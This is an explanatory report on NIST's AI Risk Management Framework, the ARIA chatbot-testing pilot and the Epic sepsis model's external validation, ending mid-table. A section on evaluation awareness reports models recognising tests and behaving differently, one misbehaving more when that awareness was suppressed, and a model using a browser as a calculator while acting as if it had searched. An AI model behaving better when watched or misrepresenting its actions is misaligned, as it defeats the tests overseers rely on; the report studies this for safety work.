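# Testing AI systems under real conditions of use and keeping the ability to switch them off

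## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks of organisations

AI risk management means finding out what could go wrong when an organisation uses an AI system, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and being ready to act when something does go wrong. Much of this work falls to organisations that did not build the system. Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, receives about 900 repair requests a week from tenants. Four staff read them and decide which need a same-day visit. A software company offers an AI system to do the sorting, and reports that it categorised 97% of requests correctly in the company's own test on old messages from other landlords.

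The association does not yet know whether its own tenants will write differently, or send a photograph and two words at midnight. It also does not know whether the system is better than the four members of staff, or than a clearer form on the website. It has to work out who will check the sorting and how often. If the system starts to file gas leaks under routine repairs, someone needs the authority to switch it off, and someone has to do the sorting the next morning. The association is a deployer, which means an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system.

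The main American guidance on these questions is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's project web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's Information Technology Laboratory led the work and released the first version on 26 January 2023. Congress had called for the framework in a 2020 law on AI, and NIST took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts before the release. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and is not specific to any industry or type of AI. It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. This definition covers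 the repair sorter, as well as chatbots and self-driving cars.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the framework, has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and the responsibility of senior management, and applies across the other three. Map means working out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. Measure means testing and monitoring. Manage means deciding what to do about the results, up to removing the system. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory has a label, such as MEASURE 2.3, and describes in one to three sentences something an organisation should have in place. A companion Playbook suggests actions for the subcategories.

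NIST says that the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order, and that an organisation may choose only some of the subcategories. The housing association could therefore adopt the parts on testing, leave out the parts on switching systems off, and still truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF.

Four duties in the framework answer the association's questions. Organisations should test the system in conditions like those of its use, define who oversees it, compare its benefits and costs with those of the alternatives, and be able to bypass it or shut it down. NIST does not present these four as a group, and they are duties only loosely, since nobody enforces them.

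### Testing in conditions like those of use

Subcategory MEASURE 2.3 covers this kind of testing. To meet it, an organisation must measure the system's performance, in numbers or in words, show that performance in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", and record the measures. NIST's Playbook chapter *Measure* explains that tests on stored data only approximate how people will use a system, so they can predict some of its effects but cannot observe them. The remedy is deployment-context testing, which means testing a system with the users, data, workload and surroundings it will have in use, or with close copies of them.

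One suggested action is to measure false positive and false negative rates against the answers that turn out to be correct in the deployer's own setting. If 18 of the 900 weekly repair requests, or 2%, need a same-day visit, a system that marked every request as routine would be right 98% of the time, one percentage point better than the product on offer, but would miss every gas leak. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless here. The association needs the false negative rate, which is the share of urgent requests that the system files as routine, and it needs its own tenants' messages to measure it.

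NIST also suggests testing in "non-optimized conditions" and, for systems that could endanger people, under heavy load and beyond the system's known limits. For a landlord, that might mean testing during a week of hard frost, when requests triple and half of them mention water. Another suggestion is to record how the test setting differed from the real one. If a trial ran in June, the person who decides in September whether to go ahead should be able to read that it did not cover frozen pipes.

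NIST does not prescribe a form of test in MEASURE 2.3. The cheapest test with live data is usually a silent trial, in which the system runs on real incoming cases while nobody acts on its output. The association's staff would go on sorting requests as before, and at the end someone would compare the system's answers with what the repair crews found. If the system missed 2% of urgent requests, the chance of seeing no misses in 150 would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or roughly 5%. So 150 urgent requests without a miss would allow the association to say, with about 95% confidence, that the system misses fewer than 2% of them. At 18 urgent requests a week, collecting 150 would take a little over eight weeks.

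A silent trial cannot show what people do with the output, because nobody sees it. To learn that, the association needs a field test, in which observers watch ordinary people use the system for its normal purpose. Tenants might, for example, write "URGENT" on every message once they know that software reads them. NIST (2026) lists its own field-testing programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), among its current research.

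A pilot goes further by putting the system into real use, on a limited scale and for a limited time, to help the organisation decide whether to use it more widely. For example, one district might use the system for three months while the organisation has yet to decide about the others. In a staged release, the organisation has already decided to go ahead. It extends the system group by group, with a check before each step and a way to reverse it. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a decision against wider use is still a likely outcome only in a pilot.

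The association can't reliably learn from any of these forms whether repairs go better with the system than they would have without it. A mild winter or a new contractor could produce the same improvement. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning requests to the system or to staff at random, so that the two groups differ, on average, in nothing else. It is also the most demanding form, especially when the harm is rare. Serious injuries from late repairs may be so few that a landlord of this size could run a trial for years without learning anything about them, and would have to use a substitute measure such as hours until the first visit.

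The forms can overlap, and a pilot may include a randomised comparison or a field test. Whichever the association chooses, the findings become outdated because the data, the surroundings and the system itself change over time in ways that alter the system's results. This is known as drift. Under MEASURE 2.4, NIST suggests comparing figures from production with those from the tests before launch, with alerts for when they diverge. NIST has since published a separate report on monitoring after deployment.

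### Who oversees the system, and how

Human oversight means that people are assigned to check, correct or stop an AI system and have the means and authority to do so. Two subcategories deal with it. Under MAP 3.4, the organisation defines what the system's operators need to know and assesses whether they know it. Under MAP 3.5, it defines, assesses and documents the oversight process itself.

NIST's *Map*, another chapter of the Playbook, describes arrangements between people and AI systems that range from fully manual to fully autonomous. A system may decide alone, pass hard cases to an expert, or give the expert an additional opinion. Two basic types of oversight recur within that range. Either a person approves each decision before it takes effect, or the system acts by itself while a person watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. Schlenoff, in a keynote for a summit of the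 American National Standards Institute, made much the same distinction between AI "copilots", where people approve each move, and AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps without waiting for instructions. He added that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

Each type has a different weakness. If a staff member spends 30 seconds approving each of the association's 900 weekly requests, the work takes seven and a half hours a week, which is manageable. But when nearly all of the system's answers are right, the staff member may start accepting them without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Watching and intervening takes less time, but it depends heavily on which requests the supervisor reads. A supervisor who reads a random one in twenty of the sorted requests has a 5% chance of seeing any particular misfiled report of a gas leak, and may see it a day late. The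 association would do better to have someone read every request that contains "gas", "smell" or "dizzy", whatever category the system gave it.

Beyond naming a responsible person, NIST suggests that organisations separate the people who oversee a system from those who use it, and include operators and overseers in tests under realistic conditions. It also suggests evaluating the oversight itself for "validity and reliability", and testing it again after any major change. This last suggestion is the most demanding and probably the least practised, since it requires organisations to treat the human check as something that may fail. The association could test its oversight by slipping a few deliberately misfiled requests into the queue and counting how many its staff catch.

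NIST asks for less training than one might expect. In its example from medicine, the aim is to use physicians' medical expertise, not to turn them into data scientists, though they do need material on the system's known limits and on where its proper use ends.

It is uncertain how well any of this works, and NIST concedes that "questions remain about how to configure humans and automation". Its reading list for MAP 3.5 begins with a 2021 article by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

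### Benefits, costs and the decision to go ahead

Under MAP 3.1 and MAP 3.2, the organisation examines and documents the repair sorter's expected benefits and potential costs, including non-monetary costs, to judge whether the system is worth having. NIST describes harms ranging from minor annoyance to serious injury, and suggests involving people outside the team that built or runs the system in asking who or what could be harmed, when, and how. To assess the benefits, it suggests comparing the system with how well humans do the same task, which organisations often haven't measured. If the association has never counted how many urgent requests its four members of staff overlook, it cannot tell whether a system that misses 2% is an improvement.

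The third piece is MANAGE 2.1, where NIST asks organisations to take into account "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" as well as resources. In *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on the last function, NIST explains that AI systems may not be the right solution for a given task. The suggested actions cover non-automated methods, partly automated methods and changes of procedure. For the landlord, the obvious alternative is a web form that asks "Can you smell gas?" and shows an emergency number to anyone who ticks yes.

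A narrower AI system can also be an alternative. Under MAP 3.3, NIST contrasts an open-ended chatbot with one that gives template answers along a fixed path. The open-ended chatbot's risks are hard to list because people can ask it anything. The narrower system does less, and the organisation can test most of what it does.

NIST gives no method for weighing saved staff hours and faster repairs against one additional missed gas leak every few months, which have no common unit. Instead, each organisation sets its own limit on risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. MAP 1.5 covers risk tolerance, the level and type of risk that an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. NIST suggests identifying a maximum above which the organisation will not deploy the system, or will retire it early.

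Organisations make the "go/no-go" decision, whether to continue with a system, more than once. After the Map function, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision before it has spent much. Under MANAGE 1.1, it decides again, using test results to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. NIST says the decision can take the views of interested parties into account but should stay independent of their financial or reputational interests. An organisation may also decide not to continue because the risks are prohibitively difficult to work out.

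The condition of independence is hard to meet. At the housing association, the manager who found the product, argued for the budget and announced it to the board is likely to be the person who reads the trial results. Writing down a limit before the trial starts gives some protection, because changing it afterwards at least leaves a trace. Organisations should also record the risk that remains after all the precautions, which NIST calls residual risk, for the users and later buyers who will bear it.

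### Bypassing a system or shutting it down

A careful decision to go ahead can still turn out wrong, or become wrong as conditions change. For such cases, NIST asks in subcategory MANAGE 2.4 for working mechanisms, and for people who understand that it is their job to use them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results do not fit their intended use. Superseding a system means bypassing it with another process, so the staff go back to sorting the requests themselves, perhaps while the software keeps running in the background. Disengaging it means disconnecting it from the work, so that its categories no longer reach the repair crews. Deactivating it means turning it off, temporarily or permanently.

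A departure from intended use need not be harmful, as NIST notes at the outset, so it does not always call for removal. Removal may become necessary when negative effects arise, and NIST lists five situations as examples:

1. The system has come to the end of its life.
2. The risks that the organisation has found are greater than its tolerance.
3. Adequate measures against the risk are beyond what the organisation is able to do.
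4. The measures that it could take would still fall short of law, regulation, standards or accepted norms.
5. Monitoring shows a risk on its way, and nobody can find a remedy or put one in place in time.

Under this list, lack of capacity is a reason to stop using a system. A large company with its own engineers might keep a faulty system and repair it, while a small landlord with the same fault in the same system should consider taking it out of use. An organisation also does not have to wait until someone is hurt, because an approaching risk with no timely remedy is enough reason to stop.

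To do any of this at the right moment, the organisation needs a stop threshold, which is a measured limit, set in advance, at which it bypasses the system or shuts it down. NIST makes such thresholds part of continual monitoring and suggests reviewing them regularly, but gives no values. The housing association might decide to return to manual sorting in any week in which it finds two or more urgent requests filed as routine. Suppose it tolerates a miss rate of 2% and receives 18 urgent requests a week. A system with exactly that miss rate would still produce two or more misses in about 5% of weeks, each time causing a needless stop. If the miss rate rose to 10%, this would happen in about 55% of weeks, and the association would on average notice the problem within two weeks.

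Whether this is a good rule depends on how much harm a needless stop would do compared with two weeks of bad sorting. A landlord with ten times as many requests would need a different number, because two misses a week would be normal even for a system that works as intended. The rule also assumes that the association finds out about the misses. If nobody reads the requests that the system marks as routine, the first sign of a miss may be a call from a tenant or the fire service.

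The fallback is the people, process or other system that takes over when the AI system is off. NIST mentions redundant or backup systems that keep the work going, and suggests reviewing the plans for them regularly. In the example, the fallback is the four members of staff. But organisations usually buy a sorting system to free those people for other work, and after a year two of them may have left and the others may be out of practice. Keeping a fallback ready costs money, and the comparison of costs and benefits should include that cost from the start. Otherwise the organisation overstates the saving from automation by assuming that the old staff will be there in an emergency at no cost.

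Switching off a system can also affect the people and systems connected to it, so NIST asks organisations to trace the consequences upstream and downstream before they bypass or remove a component. For example, the association's contractor may have software that plans routes from the system's categories, and it would receive none the morning after a shutdown. Under MEASURE 2.6, NIST also suggests practising the response to incidents and measuring how long the response takes and how long the system stays down. A written procedure that nobody has practised can fail for trivial reasons, such as a password that only one person knows.

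Once the system is off, the organisation should preserve the material that forensic, regulatory or legal reviewers might need. NIST does not list this material here. For the repair sorter, it would presumably include the incoming messages, the categories the system assigned, the version in use at the time, and a record of who overrode which decisions. If the software company hosts the system, much of this material is on the company's machines, and the association will have it only if the contract gives it access.

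The organisation uses these records in a root cause analysis, an internal inquiry into why the failure happened. NIST wants it to cover the failure's causes and effects, and the chances of repairing the system and using it again. The inquiry also covers the organisation's own processes, which matters because the model may not be at fault. For example, someone may have changed the web form so that messages now arrive cut off after 200 characters. NIST observes that poor documentation makes the search for causes harder for deployers who rely on a model that another company trained.

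For the last step, returning an updated system to service, NIST suggests setting criteria, decommissioning any parts that cannot meet them, and preserving those parts for later study. It would make sense for the association to set the criteria before there is pressure to restart, and passing a new silent trial is an obvious candidate. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies also issued voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced AI. These include confirming containment before AI agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

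GOVERN 6.2 also calls for contingency processes in case a high-risk third-party system or data source fails. Under MANAGE 3.1, NIST suggests that deployers monitor third-party systems themselves, rather than rely on the supplier's monitoring, and retire those that exceed their risk tolerance.

### The international standard and the pending revision

Organisations outside the United States are more likely to encounter these duties in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. NIST offers tables, called crosswalks, that match parts of the AI RMF with parts of other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001.

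Testing in the AI RMF corresponds roughly to the control on verification and validation in ISO/IEC 42001, and oversight to the controls on roles and on responsible use. The weighing of benefits and harms is closest to the standard's required impact assessment, though that assessment is more about effects on people and society than about whether a web form would do the job. The match for MANAGE 2.4 is looser. The standard has a control on operation and monitoring and a general clause on correcting failures, but none of the controls in its annex deals only with switching a system off. An outside body can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST offers no such certification for the AI RMF.

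NIST is revising its framework. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, directed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 27 March 2026 NIST told its advisory committee that it would be working on a revised AI RMF, but version 1.0 was still current in early December 2026. A revised Playbook is to follow the framework. A separate document for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, is still at the concept note stage, and NIST released that note in April 2026.

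The changes the White House requested do not alter the wording of the four duties, but they do affect the category that contains GOVERN 3.2, under which an organisation defines who does what in overseeing AI systems. The category's heading is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST deletes the category, it will have to move GOVERN 3.2 elsewhere or lose it. NIST may also change more than the White House requested.

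### How much the framework can achieve

The main criticism of the AI RMF is that an organisation can follow it without becoming any safer. The framework is voluntary, and none of its 72 subcategories sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum error rate, a minimum trial length or a deadline for switching off a failing system. Much of what NIST asks for is documentation, so a landlord could document a poor test, a nominal overseer and a very high risk tolerance and still have an entry under every heading. There is also little evidence about whether the framework reduces harm. NIST collects examples of organisations that use it, but showing that they cause less harm would require comparing them with organisations that don't. This lack of evidence is at odds with MEASURE 2.13, under which organisations should evaluate whether their own measurements are effective.

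The usual defence of leaving out numerical limits is that the right threshold depends on the setting. For the repair sorter, a limit of two misses a week is sensible for one landlord but unreasonable for another ten times its size, and it would mean nothing for a system that reads X-rays. Because NIST writes for every industry, any numbers it gave would have been wrong for most of its readers. It sends organisations first to the rules of their own sector, which may already set such limits, and asks them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where those rules do not.

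That is a fair answer to the complaint about missing numbers, but it doesn't address the rest of the criticism. NIST could have asked every deployer to set a threshold for stopping the system before launch, publish it, and let an outsider check whether it was followed, without specifying the value itself. It suggests some of these measures, such as independent assessors, but organisations are free to decline them. Lawmakers and governments have since made some of the duties binding, including the European Union in its AI Act and the US government for its own agencies. Evidence from actual systems is needed to determine whether the duties reduce harm.

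## The ARIA pilot: comparing laboratory tests with use by ordinary people

A benchmark measures an AI system's answers to a fixed set of test questions. It can't show whether people would ask those questions in practice, notice mistakes in the answers, or act on the answers. NIST set up its ARIA programme to study these behaviours. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, argue that accuracy and risk need separate measurement, because a system can do its job well and still contribute to harm. They add that benchmark questions sometimes leak into a model's training data, which inflates its score.

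The pilot, ARIA 0.1, ran in the autumn of 2024. NIST's November 2025 report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), describes how five organisations submitted seven applications. All were chatbots built on large language models, the type of AI that generates text. NIST put them through scripted tests, deliberate attacks and ordinary use.

### Scenarios and testers

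NIST did not want to run tests with real personal data, so it used harmless stand-ins for the risks it had in mind. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, set out three scenarios:

- **TV Spoilers:** The application discusses a television series without revealing plot points that the user doesn't want to know. The spoilers stand for private or dangerous information.
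- **Meal Planner:** The application fits recipes and shopping lists to a user's diet, allergies or budget. The risk under study is that AI works worse for some groups of people than for others.
- **Pathfinder:** The application helps to plan a trip. The risk is that it states false information with confidence, such as a three-hour flight from Los Angeles to Sydney.

For each scenario, NIST set rules, called guardrails, for what information the application must not release and what it may release. An application could break the guardrails by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. A TV chatbot that refused to discuss anything, for example, would reveal no spoilers but would still fail.

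The lowest level of testing, model testing, checked whether an application could do what its developer claimed. The script had only three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. All eight Meal Planner prompts concerned the same Fourth of July barbecue. The requirements changed from prompt to prompt and included suiting a vegetarian, staying within a $50 budget, accommodating a nut allergy and keeping the food as raw as possible.

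In red teaming, people deliberately tried to make the applications fail. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the online exercise, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, though the organisers specifically invited people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers, security specialists and lawyers. NIST asked participants to extract spoilers, obtain recipes with forbidden ingredients, or get a chatbot to recommend something like driving from San Diego to Honolulu. The exercise was also a qualifier for a later in-person event, so participants had a reason to try hard.

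The field testers were volunteers from the federal government who were to use the applications normally. Before each of the three scenarios, they talked with an application about any topic they liked. They then chatted within the scenario until they felt they had the information they needed, choosing their own series, meals and destinations. NIST did not tell them which application they were using.

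### From dialogues to scores

Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues from the three levels. They first assessed whether the application had broken a guardrail, then how useful, relevant and natural the conversation was. Guardrail violations proved hard to judge. The appendices to the pilot report (NIST, 2025) list 964 risk assessments. Annotators found a violation in 185, found none in 445 and could not decide in 111. In the other 223, they did not reach the guardrail question because of their answer to an earlier one. They found violations in 29% of the assessments with a clear answer. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, the share was 18% (49 of 267). Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use, because many of the dialogues came from people who were trying to cause failures.

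The testers also gave their own views. After each scenario, field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, for example from unhelpful to helpful and from inaccurate to accurate. They said whether they trusted the application, whether it had revealed a spoiler or ignored a dietary restriction, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took. With both kinds of evidence, NIST could look for cases where an application gave someone bad information and the person didn't notice.

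NIST combined all this in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a measurement tree. Individual answers and annotations are the leaves. Each point above them summarises the points below it, up to a single risk score from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST official Mark Przybocki said that a single number is often not enough for systems this complex. With a tree, a reader can trace the overall score back to the answers and annotations that produced it.

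*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for three example trees, and NIST's published scores make it possible to follow one of them. For the Meal Planner application, annotators' judgements of the scripted dialogues gave five item scores: 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for response quality, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction. Their mean is 6.30. Model testing had no questionnaire, because an engineer ran the script, so 6.30 is also the score for the whole model-testing level.

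The field testing score is 2.80, the mean of two branches of the tree. One is the mean of the annotators' scores, 3.56, and the other is the median of the testers' own answers, 2.03. Red teaming scores 3.39. The application's overall risk score is the maximum of the three levels rather than their mean, so it is 6.30.

Using the maximum prevents one bad level from being hidden by averaging, but the level with the least data can then determine the result. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high Meal Planner scores came from small samples. Using a mean at the top of the tree would have given an overall score of 4.16.

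### Where the levels agreed and differed

The three example trees cover three applications, each on a different task, so only the differences within each row below are informative.

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

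The scripted test showed less risk than use by people did for Pathfinder and TV Spoilers, but about twice as much for Meal Planner. Because the difference went in both directions, these results don't support skipping the field test and adding a safety margin to the scripted score instead. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the Meal Planner result, but the pilot can't distinguish between them. Users may have missed faults that annotators saw, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the script may have been a poor imitation of how people plan meals.

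In TV Spoilers, the field testers' typical answers scored 0.0, the best possible result, on whether the application had revealed spoilers, while annotators of the field dialogues gave guardrail violations a score of 3.26. The scores may differ because the questionnaire covered only revealed spoilers, whereas annotators also counted permitted information that the application held back. Testers may also have overlooked spoilers, which is easy to do with a series one hasn't seen.

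On a scale from 0 to 10, the same testers gave the application 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. That score corresponds to the midpoint of the original seven-point scale, so they were probably lukewarm rather than unhappy. Their answers still made field testing the worst level for this application. Using the mean of the testers' five item scores instead of the median would have lowered the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46 and made red teaming the worst level.

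There was some agreement too. Ratings were favourable more often than not, and unnatural dialogue, superfluous information and broken guardrails recurred across the applications. The finding on superfluous information is weaker than it looks, because its field-testing scores were almost identical (7.41, 7.42 and 7.42) for three different applications on three different tasks. The whole pilot also had only 65 annotations in the category that includes this item, so the scores may reflect how NIST measured it more than what the applications did.

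### What the pilot cannot show

The three example trees draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 sessions. In their plan, Schwartz and colleagues expected a fully operational ARIA to involve hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. With 19 field testers across three applications, one or two unusual testers could noticeably change a score, and CoRIx does not yet include a measure of uncertainty. NIST therefore declines to rank the applications. It also does not use ARIA to certify products.

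Each tree pairs one application with one task, so the scores can't show whether Meal Planner did worst because of the application or because planning meals is harder. Comparing applications would require testing several on the same task, with enough testers for each.

The tasks were also artificial. Someone who asks for a gluten-free recipe because NIST suggested the topic has less at stake than someone who will be ill if the recipe is wrong. NIST asked testers whether they would cook the meal, but it didn't observe whether they did. Its plan describes field testing as taking place under "pseudo-real world conditions", which seems right. Using TV spoilers as a stand-in for private medical records also assumes that a model would protect both in much the same way. It might not, since its developer has probably trained it specifically to protect personal data.

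For a deployer, the pilot's design is more useful than its findings. The housing association could test its repair sorter the same way, using scripted messages, staff who try to fool the system and tenants who use it normally, and have the same people judge the results of all three.

### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of staged tests has become more serious since the pilot. Recent language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is in real use. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because it may behave badly in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

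Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live setting. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Needham and colleagues (2025), using different records, had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for tasks in which a model works as an agent.

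Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Size may explain part of the difference, since the lowest-scoring Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to the company's smallest and cheapest line.

A model asked directly whether it is being tested may recognise more tests than it would notice unprompted. Researchers therefore also count how often a model says in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Apollo Research study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

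These counts are probably too low, because a model can detect that it is being tested without writing it down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical classifier trained on the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models. The same month, it also reported significant rates of such awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words.

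It is harder to establish how much this changes results, but there is some evidence. In its system card (test report) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it was withholding the full results of a test suite that gave the model opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real case. OpenAI has also stated that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

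More direct evidence comes from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that card, the model then cooperated more with human misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer against misuse than it was. This conclusion is tentative because inhibiting internal representations can also disturb other parts of a model's behaviour.

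### Tests built from records of real use

One response is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a recent ChatGPT conversation, with identifying details removed, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes its own reply to that message. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is used to forecast how often it will occur after release. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

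The models were much less likely to recognise these simulated conversations as tests than they were traditional evaluations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations. It appeared to rely heavily on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions.

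The forecasts were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. When the frequency of a behaviour involving content that OpenAI prohibits changed by at least that factor between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

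Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

A much simpler way to predict a new model's behaviour is to assume that it will misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Behaviour had changed substantially in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of them. These categories matter most for a decision to release, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

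Some limits would remain even with perfect engineering. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it, so OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe harms. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. A similar problem affects tests of dangerous behaviour in high-stakes work. The UK AI Security Institute compared its tests with records of its own staff using a coding agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) raises the possibility that models will always recognise some tests, because a model might reasonably suspect a test when given a task that nobody yet gives to AI.

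Replayed conversations may also carry traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, the original model still affected how test-like the conversations seemed. OpenAI's figure of 5.1% comes from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had started, so there was no mismatch between models. The figure might be higher for a new model continuing an old model's conversations, and probably higher still if the old model came from another company. Li and colleagues recommend using records from the same family of models where possible.

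Outside auditors can rarely use companies' records of user conversations, since companies keep them private. Williams and colleagues instead tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat, but this was still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

A deployer that keeps its own records is better placed to test a system than an auditor. Before accepting each new version of the sorter, the housing association could run last January's repair requests through it, including those about frozen pipes, and compare the categories with what the repair crews found. But like a silent trial, this would not show whether staff notice when the sorter misfiles a report of a gas leak.

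## The Epic sepsis alert: hospital testing, drift and deactivation

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so they can check an AI system's predictions against outcomes, which NIST could not do with its volunteers' meal plans. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it when the only performance figures came from its developer. Researchers at one of them, the University of Michigan, later showed that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. By then the hospital had already switched the alert off once, for a different reason.

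### What the model predicts

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that stops organs from working properly. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) reports in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* that it affects 1.7 million US adults a year. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Common signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, can resemble those of other conditions. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, so even a few hours' warning could save lives.

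More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which released its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from a patient's record, including whether the patient has received antibiotics, and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher then at the university, explains that the score represents the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours. Epic suggested setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. With a threshold that low, many alerts would be false even if the scores were exactly right.

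According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health organisations, not including Michigan. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, also called the AUROC, measures how well the score separates patients with sepsis from those without. Hospitals received the model as part of record software they already had, and by June 2021 Epic counted 170 customers for it. That month, about three years after the model's release, the Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation.

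### The validation at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range.

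At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. For every 1,000 admissions, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| Patients without sepsis | 159 | 774 |

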